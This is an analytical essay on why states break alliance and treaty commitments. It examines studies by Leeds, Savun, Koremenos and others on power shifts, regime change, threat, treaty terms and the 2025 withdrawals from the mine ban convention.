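In Leeds's wartime data, a state whose alliance promise had come due was more likely to break it if its own share of world capability had changed since signing. A footnote in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* reports a second measure, the change since signing in the ratio between the two allies' capabilities, which had no statistically significant effect. The data therefore lend little support to the idea that a state will break its word if it outgrows its ally.

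### World share and partner ratio

Suppose two allies each hold 5% of world capability when they sign and 10% when war begins. Both shares have doubled, so Leeds's main measure records a power shift for each state, even though their power relative to each other is unchanged. Now suppose two other allies start at 10% each, and one rises to 10.9% while the other falls to 9.1%. Neither share has changed by a tenth of its original value, so the main measure records no shift, although the first ally is now about 1.2 times as strong as the second.

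An online chapter with code for such calculations, *Commitment Problems*, gives a formula for the shift between two states, A and B:

shift = 1 − (A's old share × B's new share) ÷ (A's new share × B's old share)

If the fraction is above 1, the user inverts it before subtracting it from 1. The result is 0 when the balance between the two states has stayed the same, and it approaches 1 as the balance shifts heavily toward one state.

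| Pair | Shares at signing | Shares later | Change in each share | Ratio later | Shift between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 5% and 5% | 10% and 10% | +100% and +100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| They drift apart | 10% and 10% | 10.9% and 9.1% | +9% and −9% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| One grows alone | 10% and 10% | 12% and 10% | +20% and 0 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

If world share is what matters, the allies that grew together are a greater risk to each other than the allies whose power diverged. Each state that doubled its share can now do more to defend itself against outsiders, so it needs its ally less. Leeds and Savun use world shares in their peacetime study for much the same reason. They think the members' power relative to potential adversaries matters most, because alliances provide security against other states.

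World share is only a rough guide to that standing, because it counts adversaries, friends and distant countries alike. If a state's one serious enemy collapses while a distant country grows by the same amount, the state's share doesn't change, even though it no longer has much need for an ally.

Leeds's result implies that a government can't protect itself by keeping pace with a growing partner, because the partner's own growth predicts violation. A partner in decline is also a risk, since Leeds found that losses of power predict violation too. Suppose A drops from 10% of world capability to 7% while B stays at 10%. B is now about 1.4 times as strong as A, but on Leeds's evidence A's promise, rather than B's, has become less reliable.

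These results don't rule out an effect of the ratio. Leeds had data on only 28 violations, and a state that gains world share usually gains on its ally too, as in the last row of the table. The effects of the two measures can therefore be separated only in the less common cases where the measures don't move together.

The ratio is also a poor measure for very unequal allies. Suppose a great power with 10% of world capability has an ally with 0.1%, and the ally grows to 0.15%. The ratio falls from 100 to about 67, a shift of 0.33 on the scale above, or twice the shift between the allies that drifted apart. Yet the great power's share of the pair's combined capability falls only from 99% to 98.5%, so neither ally's calculations would change much. In Leeds and Savun's sample, 47% of the alliances join a major power to a minor one. If Leeds's wartime sample has a similar mix, changes of this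 kind could have hidden a real effect of the ratio among more equal allies.

The peacetime study can't show whose power matters because it codes each alliance as a unit. Suppose a state breaks an alliance in 1% of years if its own power is unchanged and in 3% if it has changed. A two-member alliance in which one state's power has changed then breaks in about 4% of years. If instead the state whose power changed stays at 1% and its partner, disappointed with the ally it now has, goes up to 3%, the alliance still breaks in about 4% of years, so the data look the same.

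Leeds's wartime study is better suited to this question because each case is one state's decision. The ratio changes whenever the partner's power does, so its weak result is a hint, but only a hint, that governments respond less to changes in their ally's power than to changes in their own. Long's reanalysis also included the deciding state's change in power, but neither the ally's change nor the ratio, so it adds no evidence on this question.

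### A yes-or-no measure

Both studies code a power shift as yes or no, so a state that has grown by 11% gets the same code as one that has grown tenfold. Leeds and Savun checked thresholds from 5% to 30%, which guards against a result that depends on one particular cut-off but doesn't show that bigger shifts are more dangerous.

To see why, imagine two worlds. In one, shifts above 30% raise the yearly risk of a break from 2% to 6%, and smaller shifts have no effect. In the other, any shift above 5% raises the risk from 2% to 4%, however large it is. Suppose that in both worlds the alliance-years are split equally among shifts below 5%, between 5% and 10%, between 10% and 30%, and above 30%. A researcher who compares the alliances above a threshold with those below it would find the following yearly risks.

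| Threshold | Only shifts above 30% matter | All shifts above 5% matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% above, 2% below | 4% above, 2% below |
| 10% | 4% above, 2% below | 4% above, 3% below |
| 30% | 6% above, 2% below | 4% above, 3.3% below |

In both worlds, alliances above the threshold are at greater risk wherever it is set, so the researcher could truthfully report that the choice of threshold doesn't affect the conclusion. The worlds differ in whether the gap in risk widens or narrows as the threshold rises. Leeds and Savun report that their inferences held, but that doesn't show how the size of the estimate changed.

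Leeds and Savun do not estimate how much the risk rises with each further increase in the size of the shift. They explain that a continuous measure is difficult to use when a change in either member counts. This is a real difficulty, but they could have used the larger of the two members' changes or entered the two changes separately. Entering them separately would also have shown whether it matters if one member changes or both do.

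The 154% increase in the yearly risk of violation is an average over every shift above a tenth, so nobody can use these results to predict what a very large shift would do. The risk might keep rising with the size of the shift, or it might level off quickly because a government whose power has grown by half has already reconsidered all its alliances.

Shifts near the threshold can also reflect something quite different from what the theory describes. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, mention that Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Poland had the same share of the world total on all six measures in the index, and nothing else changed, this would raise its capability share by a tenth, which is the threshold. But Poland wasn't becoming less dependent on its alliance, and it also asked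 the United States to base nuclear weapons on its territory. A government that feels threatened may arm itself and hold on to its allies at the same time, and a yes-or-no code for power would treat it like a government that no longer needs them.

In Long's re-analysis, a routine check of the model's form gave a borderline result (p = 0.093), which weakly suggests that the equation may be too simple. One remedy would be to let the effect of one factor depend on another. For example, a gain in power could then matter more for a major power than for a minor one. Long did not try such combinations because he had no theoretical reason to pick any of them. That was sensible with so few cases, since a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that fits by luck.

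### Old treaties and changed members

Older alliances are more likely to contain a member whose power has changed. Leeds found a correlation of 0.59 between an alliance's age and a change in power, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, rather than the change in power, may therefore explain why states break old promises. The ministers who signed may have died or retired, and the danger they feared may have passed.

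Some link between a treaty's age and changes in its signatories' power is unavoidable, because even small random changes add up. Suppose a state's share of world capability moves up or down at random by a typical 3% a year. The chance that it differs from its starting value by more than a tenth is about 10% after four years, nearly a third after eleven, and about a half after twenty-five.

Leeds checked whether the age of an alliance explained the violations and found that it had no statistically significant effect once she accounted for changes since signing. If age itself caused violations, it should still have helped predict them among states that hadn't changed. The result favours change over age as the explanation, but the two are closely linked, and a sample with 28 violations can't separate them cleanly. Age could still matter a little, or matter through changes that the index doesn't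 measure.

The peacetime study addresses this worry better because its model compares only alliances of the same age. The higher risk that Leeds and Savun found therefore can't come from the changed alliances being older.

### Former enemies

The ratio of power between two states should matter a great deal when they are former enemies, because in the bargaining model, what each side can demand depends on how it would fare in a war against the other. The ratio should matter less between allies, since they don't normally plan to fight each other.

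The same pairs of states could instead be former enemies whose peace settlement divides a disputed territory equally. This example again assumes, crudely, that each side's chance of winning a new war equals its share of their combined capability, and that war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. A state gains by fighting only if 0.9 times its chance of winning is more than the half it already holds, so its chance must be above 55.6%. It must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as its rival.

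The two enemies that each doubled their share of world capability are still evenly matched, so neither would gain by reopening the settlement. A study that used world shares would still record two large power shifts. The pair whose shares drifted to 10.9% and 9.1% now has a power ratio of 1.2, which is close to the point where its settlement is at risk, but the same study would record no shift. For peace settlements, Leeds's main measure could therefore rank the safer pair as the riskier one.

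If the ratio reaches 1.5, the stronger state can demand at least another 4% of the territory, and the weaker state would lose less by giving way than by fighting. On this reasoning, an unforeseen shift in the ratio leads first to a demand for new terms, and to war only if the two sides misjudge each other or can't trust any new deal. The old terms would survive a larger shift if war were more destructive. If it destroyed a fifth of the territory's value instead of a tenth, the stronger state would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as its rival to gain by fighting.

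Leeds and Savun treat agreements not to fight as a separate subject. They exclude pure non-aggression pacts because they believe that whatever determines how long peace lasts also determines when these pacts begin and end, and they cite Werner's 1999 work on that question. Their results therefore provide little evidence about peace settlements. Leeds's weak result for the ratio also doesn't count against the bargaining model, which predicts trouble when power shifts between rivals, not allies.

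Some alliance treaties don't fit this division neatly because they also settle a border or guarantee a minority's rights, which gives the allies something to fight over. The ratio might matter only for these treaties, and an average over all alliances would hide its effect.

### The years after 1944

Leeds's wartime cases, which Long reused, end in 1944, before nuclear weapons, decolonisation and most defence pacts, so they can't show whether the link between power shifts and broken wartime promises continued after that.

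The overall rate of kept promises seems to have fallen sharply. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found a rate of 50% in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, which includes wars up to 2003. In an unpublished paper, Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay found a similar rate, 52%, for 1816 to 1991.

The rate is lower still for defence pacts alone, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a critical review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). She counts 59 tests of defence pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data for 1816 to 1944 and 43 for 1945 to 2003. The pacts were fulfilled in 41.18% of tests over the whole period and 13.95% in the later one. Those percentages correspond to 42 of 102 tests overall and 6 of 43 after 1944, which leaves 36 of 59, or 61%, for the earlier years.

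Power shifts alone can't explain a fall this large. In Leeds's model, a state whose power had changed had a 41% chance of breaking its promise. Even if every ally tested after 1944 had been through a power shift, that rate would produce about 18 broken promises in 43 tests, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures imply 37. The comparison is rough because the two studies count differently. Still, either governments became less faithful for some other reason, the later wars tested an unusual set of promises, or the coding rules suit the later period badly.

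Storm argues for the last two. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a pact as tested only when a war between states kills at least 500 people in battle within twelve months, and such wars have become less common. War tested 53% of the 104 defence pacts in force at some point between 1816 and 1944, and 19% of the 178 in force at some point between 1945 and 2003. NATO isn't among the tested pacts. The only attack that has led its members to invoke their mutual defence clause was al-Qaeda's on 11 September 2001, and the data exclude attacks by non-state groups.

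The pacts that were tested were also more likely to be tested several times, and many belonged to fairly weak states. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on the strongest powers. If so, the fall in kept promises may partly reflect the tendency Smith describes for attackers to avoid firm alliances, which could have mattered more once the firmest alliances had nuclear backing.

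Storm also objects to how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define help. They require an ally to take part in the war, which means losing at least 100 soldiers in battle or sending at least 1,000 troops. Arms deliveries, a show of force or a limited use of force don't qualify. By this standard, the United States broke every defence promise that came due between 1945 and 2003. Storm finds five such cases in the data, and they raise doubts about the coding.

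Two of the five come from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. A third comes from the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Most American bilateral defence treaties oblige each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and it is debatable whether this wording requires a government to go to war.

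Reading the treaties can also confirm that a state was obliged to act. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, Pakistan and the United States both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which required the United States to act only against communist aggression. But a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence.

These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the 14% figure. Storm's proposal to count successful deterrence as a sign of reliability is less convincing. An alliance that nobody attacks may have deterred its enemies, or it may have had no enemies planning to attack. Without evidence of what potential attackers were planning, counting every unattacked alliance as reliable would be the opposite mistake from the one Storm criticises. Coding choices matter a lot, since Chiba, Johnson and Leeds recently put the overall rate at about two-thirds.

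A lower rate of kept promises wouldn't show that power shifts had stopped mattering. If violations became twice as common both among states whose power had changed and among states whose power hadn't, the overall rate of kept promises would fall, but the ratio of the two groups' violation rates would stay the same. Testing the link requires comparing those two groups after 1944, which an overall count of kept and broken promises doesn't do.

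The best evidence for the later period is Leeds and Savun's peacetime study, which follows alliances up to 2001. But its estimate combines data from nearly two centuries, so a strong effect before 1945 could mask a weak one afterwards.

Their measure of power can also mislead after 1945, because decolonisation added dozens of new states to the world total. If the new states increased that total by an eighth, two old allies' shares would each fall by more than the 10% threshold. Both would appear to have lost power, and only by comparing them with each other could we see that their relative position had not changed.

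## Whether power, government or threat does most to end agreements

Power is not all that can change after two states sign an alliance. A revolution may bring in a government with different aims, their shared enemy may disappear, or one of them may find a better partner. Leeds and Savun included all of these changes in the same model, so the estimate for each one controls for the others. They report the percentages in the first column below, and the other figures follow from their coefficients.

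| Change | Risk of violation or renegotiation | Risk of violation or abrogation alone | Approximate 95% range for violation | Risk of renegotiation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed since signing | +88% | +154% | +39% to +365% | +30% |
| A member's political institutions have changed since signing | +53% | +76% | +4% to +196% | +15% |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen since signing | +62% | +37% | −15% to +122% | +67% |
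| A member forms a new outside alliance that year | +226% | +119% | +45% to +229% | +520% |

Power has the largest estimated effect on broken treaties, but the uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal. The difference between power and institutions could easily be due to chance. The difference between power and threat is larger, but still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The percentages also compare different kinds of change, using thresholds that aren't equivalent. Leeds and Savun record a change in power at 10%, a change in institutions at two points on a Polity scale, and a fall in threat at 30%. If they had counted only full revolutions as changes in institutions, the second row might look very different.

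The factor that raises the risk most doesn't necessarily end the most alliances, because the number it ends also depends on how often the factor occurs. If power shifts and changes of government each multiplied the risk by 2.5, but 70% of alliance-years followed a power shift and only 20% followed a change of government, power shifts would account for about half of all violations and changes of government for about a quarter. Leeds and Savun don't report how common each change was.

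### New partners

The 226% figure for new outside alliances is the most striking in the table, but it is also the least reliable. Leeds and Savun call it "probably misleading", since some governments look for a new ally because they have already decided to leave the old one.

Italy's change of sides in 1915 shows how hard it is to tell whether a new treaty ends an old alliance or is a symptom of its decline. On 26 April, Italy secretly promised Britain, France and Russia that it would join the war on their side, and about a week later it renounced the Triple Alliance. The old alliance was already weak by then. Italy had refused to fight for Austria-Hungary in 1914 and had spent months bargaining with both camps over territory, so the better offer may not be what ended the alliance, even though the new treaty came first. Annual data can hide even the order of events, because a state that breaks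 one treaty in March and signs another in June has done both in the same year.

The effect of a new outside alliance is also shorter-lived than the others. The variable applies only to the year in which a member forms the alliance, whereas a power shift counts for as long as the member's capability share stays more than a tenth away from its level at signing. At a baseline risk of 2% a year, about 18 in 100 alliances would be broken within ten years. One new outside alliance would raise that number to about 20, and a power shift that lasted all ten years would raise it to about 41.

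### Revolutions and inherited treaties

A new system of government can end an alliance even if the balance of power hasn't changed. Leaders choose foreign policies partly to stay in office, and a leader who answers to an electorate has to satisfy different people than one who answers to an army or a party. The ally may also want to leave if it dislikes the new regime.

When the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, Russia was losing a war that its alliances obliged it to keep fighting. The new government depended on soldiers and workers who wanted peace, and it regarded the Allied governments as class enemies. It published the tsar's secret treaties and renounced all of Russia's alliances.

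In 1991, the Soviet Union broke up and the Communist Party lost power, but the new Russian government promised to continue all Soviet treaties. Leeds and Savun say that the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties required this. That can't be the full explanation, because the convention did not enter into force until 1996. Russia also had reason to present itself as the same state under a new name, because it wanted to keep the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

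In 1991 Russia accepted the defence treaty that the Soviet Union had signed with North Korea in 1961, but this didn't commit Russia to keep it for ever. Russia later changed its policy without breaking the treaty, by declining to renew it, and the treaty lapsed in 1996.

Russia had lost a great deal of power in both 1917 and 1991, so neither case isolates the effect of a new government. Its political system also changed both times, yet it repudiated its earlier promises in 1917 and upheld them in 1991, which suggests that the new government's aims mattered. Keeping those promises was also a heavier burden in 1917, when Russia could honour its alliances only by continuing to fight, than in 1991, when nobody was asking it to go to war.

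The statistical evidence on regime change was mixed before Leeds and Savun. In *Regime Change and the Restructuring of Alliances*, Siverson and Starr (1994) studied regime changes in Europe between 1816 and 1965 to test whether policy preferences move alliances, against the neorealist view that alliances follow from the distribution of power among states. They found that states whose type of regime changed also tended to change their set of allies. But a state can do that by adding an ally, so this is not direct evidence that new regimes break treaties. Bennett tested the ending of alliances more directly in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* and found no significant link to regime change.

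An outside power may also cause both a change of government and a change of allies. After 1945, the Soviet Union installed communist governments in much of eastern Europe and signed alliances with them. The data would show new regimes followed by new allies, although Moscow had arranged both.

### Who keeps the leader in office

Polity scores don't change when one general overthrows another and draws support from a different region or class. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel therefore collected data on which groups supported each leader for *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*.

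They looked for cases in which a new leader depended on different domestic interests from the last one. QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry for a later dataset of this kind, gives a fuller definition of a change in the "source of leader support" (SOLS). Coders identify each leader and each transfer of power, then work out which groups the leader needs to keep and exercise power. They record a change if those groups differ from the ones the predecessor needed. The yearly count leaves out minor changes and any that last less than 30 days.

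The study covers two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. In non-democracies, a change in the leader's supporting groups was associated with abrogation before the scheduled end date. In democracies, such a change made no difference to the probability of an early end. This is surprising at first sight, because democracies replace their leaders more often, so their promises might be expected to be less stable.

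Democratic leaders may find it harder to abandon a treaty because they usually need the agreement of other institutions, and voters may object. In an earlier article, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds describe the argument that citizens who care about their country's reputation will be less likely to re-elect a leader who breaks its promises. They also note that several studies support the claim that democracies break fewer promises.

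Leeds and Savun also report that the risk of violation is 55% lower when the members are democracies. Their variable counts democratic members, from zero to two, and the coefficient implies a 55% reduction for each, so the risk for two democracies would be about 79% lower than for two non-democracies. Only 7% of their alliances joined two democracies, so the 79% figure relies heavily on the model's assumption that the second democracy lowers the risk by the same proportion as the first.

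In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch examined whether states helped their allies in conflicts and concluded that democracies were less dependable. They argued that a democratic government needs a majority, and majorities shift from one issue and election to the next, so the voters who approved of a treaty may not be the ones who decide whether to fight for it.

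The 2009 study found no added risk to democracies' alliances when a different coalition took office, which is evidence against the idea that electoral turnover is enough to make democracies unreliable. That is good evidence about peacetime, but it doesn't fully answer Gartzke and Gleditsch, because a democracy could keep an alliance in force for decades and then stay out of its ally's war. Leeds's finding that non-democracies broke more of their wartime promises is more direct evidence on this point. On balance, the evidence suggests that democracies are more reliable allies, although Nieman and Gibler may be right that their record is partly due to being in peaceful regions.

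### How to measure a threat

States mostly form alliances because they fear an enemy, so an alliance should be worth less to them once the threat recedes. Testing this requires a measure of threat for every state in every year. Treaty texts are a poor source, because only 90 of the 304 treaties in Leeds and Savun's sample name an enemy. Counting past clashes is misleading, because an alliance that deters an enemy prevents clashes without removing the threat.

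Leeds and Savun built their own measure instead. For each member in each year, they:

1. listed its neighbours and the global powers, since most conflicts involve one or the other;
2. removed every state with which it shared an alliance;
3. removed every state with a similar foreign policy, meaning a score of at least 0.775 on a standard index of similarity;
4. added up the capability shares of the states that remained;
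5. compared the total with the total in the year of signing, and recorded a fall in threat if either member's total had dropped by more than 30%.

The third step can cause large jumps in the threat level. For example, a state might have two unfriendly neighbours, with 2% and 3% of world capability, and one unfriendly great power, with 15%, giving it a threat level of 20%. If the great power's similarity score then rose from 0.77 to 0.78, that power would drop off the list and the threat level would fall by 75%, to 5%, even though relations between the two states had hardly changed.

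Leeds and Savun call their measure of changes in threat "quite approximate and probably very noisy". The estimated effect was positive at every threshold they tried from 10% to 50%, but it was statistically significant only at around 30%, where the standard errors were smallest. This is a real weakness, because a significant result at one threshold out of several may be due to luck. They chose a fairly high threshold partly because threat levels were so volatile that a low one would have counted a change in most of their cases.

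The evidence that threat matters is even weaker for broken treaties, since threat had no significant effect on violation alone. The abstract of Leeds and Savun's published article, which focuses on abrogation, mentions shifts in power, changes in institutions and new alliances as examples of changes that put a treaty at risk, but not threat.

Random errors in a measure usually make its effect look smaller than it is, so threat may matter more than these estimates suggest. Still, its effect on violations is probably modest, because when an enemy disappears, the alliance protects its members from less, but they are also less likely to have to fight for each other. Suppose a government values the protection at 10 units, expects to lose 5 by fighting for its ally, and loses 2 to consultation and planning, for a net value of 3. If the threat vanishes, the protection and the expected loss from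 war both drop to zero, and the net value is −2. If instead the government becomes so strong that the ally's protection is worth only 3, while the expected loss from war stays at 5, the net value is −4. With a penalty of 3 for breaking the treaty, the government would keep it in the first case and break it in the second.

An alliance without an enemy is therefore more likely to lapse, or to give way to a new agreement, than to be violated. Britain and Japan had allied in 1902 mainly against Russia. By 1921, Russia was in ruins and the United States disliked the alliance, so Britain and Japan agreed to replace it with a four-power treaty with the United States and France. In the table, the estimated effect of falling threat is larger on renegotiation (+67%) than on violation (+37%), which fits this pattern, but both estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

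### When a rising threat ends a treaty

Danger has the opposite effect on arms limits. A state that promises not to own a weapon gives up little while it expects peace, but much more once it expects to need the weapon.

Five states left the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The convention requires six months' notice.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
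|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments cited a growing threat as their reason for leaving. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and they wanted their forces to be free to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the following month that leaving would give the country more ways to prepare for changes in its security environment. Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, likewise attributes the five withdrawals to fear of a disadvantage in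 a war with Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines in Ukraine.

The threat from Russia was the main reason Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and the main reason it left the mine ban treaty less than three years later. The threat made an alliance more attractive to Finland and a limit on its weapons less attractive.

The mine ban doesn't bind Russia, so the five governments gave up no restraint on Russia by leaving, which made the decision much easier. If Russia had joined and kept its promise, Finland would have had to weigh the mines it could lay against the mines Russia might lay in return. A rising threat could then have made the treaty more valuable.

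A party at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so a government that fears an invasion has good reason to withdraw before one starts. That may be why these withdrawals followed a change in expectations rather than an attack.

The five withdrew by the procedure the convention provides and didn't break it, so their departure is little evidence of whether a rising threat leads states to cheat on arms limits. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in when the others left, so greater danger doesn't always lead a government to withdraw. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare all the parties that came under greater threat, including those that stayed, with the parties that didn't.

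Leeds and Savun's measure would probably miss this kind of threat. Russia was already a powerful neighbour with a different foreign policy, so it would have been on each state's list before 2022. The invasion changed these governments' beliefs about Russia's intentions, but the measure would rise only if Russia's capability share grew or other states joined the list.

### Which predictor fits which agreement

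For alliances between two states, a change in power is the best-supported predictor of a broken promise. Unlike the result for threat, the result for power doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. Power also ranked ahead of institutions as a predictor in Leeds's wartime data. Neither study shows how much more power matters.

A change of government predicts a broken alliance almost as strongly as a shift in power does, at least in non-democracies, where a change in the leader's backers is a warning sign even if the constitution stays in place. The two changes often occur together. Leeds and Savun's model multiplies their effects, so an alliance with both would be about four and a half times as likely to break in a given year as one with neither.

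A falling threat predicts which alliances will lose their purpose better than it predicts which ones a member will betray. A growing threat from a state outside the treaty is the most convincing explanation for the recent withdrawals from arms limits, but the evidence comes from a few neighbouring countries that responded to the same war.

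## Whether the terms of an agreement can help it survive a power shift

Governments negotiating a treaty know that the balance of power may change, and they can write the terms to allow for it. They can set an end date, schedule new talks, allow withdrawal after notice, or tie a military promise to trade. Such terms may help a treaty adapt to a power shift that would otherwise break it. But they may only reflect how committed the parties already were. States that trust each other may sign broad treaties and keep them, while states with doubts ask for short ones. In that case, the treaties would fare much the same whatever their terms.

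### Four kinds of terms in the alliance data

Leeds and Savun included four features of alliance texts in the same model as changes in power and government. The table shows each feature's effect on the yearly risk of two types of ending, with approximate 95% ranges.

| Term | Share of alliances | Risk of violation or abrogation | Risk of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on non-military matters | 47% | −62% (−77% to −37%) | +50% (−23% to +192%) |
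| A set duration, or conditions for ending the alliance | 70% | −3% (−41% to +61%) | +168% (+2% to +607%) |
| Formal ratification | 76% | −20% (−57% to +48%) | −60% (−86% to +16%) |
| Peacetime military coordination, for each step up a three-level scale | 33% | +102% (+49% to +173%) | +20% (−26% to +97%) |

Alliances that also covered matters such as trade, territory or minority rights were much less likely to break. Leeds and Savun had expected this, because a member that leaves such an alliance loses the other benefits too. They thought an unhappy member would ask for new military terms instead. The estimate for renegotiation is in the expected direction but too imprecise to confirm this.

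A set duration made renegotiation far more likely but had almost no effect on violation. The set-duration category also includes alliances with no end date whose texts set conditions for ending them. The range for the estimated effect on renegotiation is very wide, and its lower end is barely above zero.

The model shows no significant difference between ratified treaties and other agreements in how likely they are to be broken, even though a treaty that has gone through a parliament should be harder to break than an exchange of diplomatic notes. Ratified treaties may be harder to renegotiate, but that result is significant only by a lenient standard.

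Allies that coordinated more closely in peacetime were more likely to violate their agreements, the opposite of what Leeds and Savun predicted. The risk of violation doubled with each step from no coordination to moderate to high, so the model implies about four times the risk at the top of the scale. Leeds and Savun had expected allies that invested in joint commands and shared bases to hold on to them. Leeds and Sezi Anac had found something similar for promises that had to be carried out in war. Leeds and Savun have no firm explanation, but suggest that ambitious allies may quarrel over the arrangements before these are fully working, as Syria and Libya did.

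Governments may also demand joint commands when they already fear betrayal. Leeds and Savun raise this possibility themselves, and add that the governments that agree to cooperate on trade may be the friendly ones. In either case, the underlying relationship would explain a result that had been attributed to the terms. They answer that leaders choose terms because they expect them to work, and that deliberately chosen terms can still have an effect. That is a fair reason to expect some effect, but it doesn't help to measure one. They accept that separating the effect of the terms from that of the relationship would take a model of why governments choose the terms they do, which they didn't have.

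### Treaties that are meant to end

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has made the fullest case for end dates. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models governments that don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, but learn from experience. The less they know, the more they want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. A government that would never risk being permanently bound by a bad agreement might accept that risk for five years.

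An end date should also give a dissatisfied party a reason to wait. Suppose a power shift turns an alliance into a burden of 1 unit a year for one member, and breaking it would bring a one-off penalty of 4 units. With three years left, the member loses 3 units by staying and 4 by leaving, so it stays. With ten years left, it leaves at once. The member would therefore break a five-year treaty only if the shift came in the first year, but it would break a twenty-year treaty if the shift came at any time in the first sixteen years.

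Koremenos tested her theory on random samples of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that governments are more likely to use end dates when the future is less certain or they dislike risk more, and less likely when an end date is more burdensome. Two-thirds of the 146 treaties in that sample had an end date, according to Helfer. The share varied a lot by subject in the sample for Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, where over 80% of economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

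Koremenos's larger dataset has 234 agreements, and coders judged that 60% of them faced a high risk of unpredictable change. One group of coders assessed the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its terms, so neither group's judgments could influence the other's. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that researchers should ask how long states go on cooperating rather than how long any one agreement lasts. States often follow one short treaty with another, and they sometimes accept a permanent treaty because it is too vague to require much of them.

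End dates also seem to make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also uses a random sample, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This may be because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer.

Koremenos's main example of cooperation that outlived a change in relative strength is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, the subject of *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos, 2002). The agreement gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia dominated the market and wanted to lock in their shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. The negotiators settled the dispute by giving the agreement a fixed term, with new talks at the end. Members changed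 the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

This is a success for flexible terms, but conditions were favorable. Brazil's share fell by 8.4 percentage points over two decades, or about 0.4 points a year, and in bargaining models, states can absorb shifts this slow. Importing countries policed the quotas, so the exporters didn't have to rely on one another's word. The United States, the most important importer, took part because it feared that cheap coffee would ruin Latin American economies and help communism there.

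Members suspended the coffee quotas in 1989 because they couldn't agree on new ones, and the price of coffee then fell steeply. Koremenos, who argues that prices had recovered and the Cold War was over, is therefore too generous in comparing the end of the quota system to a patient leaving hospital after a successful treatment.

Her work also helps explain why a set duration had no visible effect on violation in Leeds and Savun's data. If governments choose end dates when they expect trouble, the alliances with end dates were riskier from the start. Suppose they were 40% riskier, and the end dates cut the risk by 30%. The two effects would almost cancel out (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98), leaving a reduction of 2%, close to the 3% in the table. But the figure would be much the same if end dates did nothing and the alliances that had them were no riskier than others.

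### Exit clauses as insurance

Governments that want a long treaty can still include a withdrawal clause, which Helfer compares to a cheap insurance policy against an agreement that turns out badly. The clause makes more states willing to join, and they may accept deeper commitments. It also lets a state that wants to stop complying say so openly instead of cheating in secret.

An exit clause also lets a state leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives its partners less reason to invest in the agreement. Negotiators therefore have to make leaving hard enough to discourage opportunists, but not so hard that states refuse to sign or end up violating the treaty instead of withdrawing.

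As a compromise, most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and some also bar withdrawal for the first few years. A state that has given notice remains bound until the period ends and stays responsible for any earlier breach. Many investment treaties also protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Such a clause helps a party that contributes early and expects its reward later, provided that somebody can enforce it. Investors can go to arbitration, but a small state that has given its neighbour military bases usually has no such remedy.

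In one random sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party can't leave under the Vienna Convention unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Two of the convention's drafters, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, thought alliances by their nature allowed a member to leave, but Waldock thought disarmament treaties did not. The final text doesn't list which types of treaty allow withdrawal, so a party that wants to leave a treaty with no exit clause may face a dispute over whether it can.

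States seldom use these clauses. *Exiting Treaties* (2005), an earlier article by Helfer, counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements (3.5%) had any withdrawals, and those averaged about eight each. The count provides little evidence about whether exit clauses prevent violations, because it doesn't record how often states broke treaties that they never formally left.

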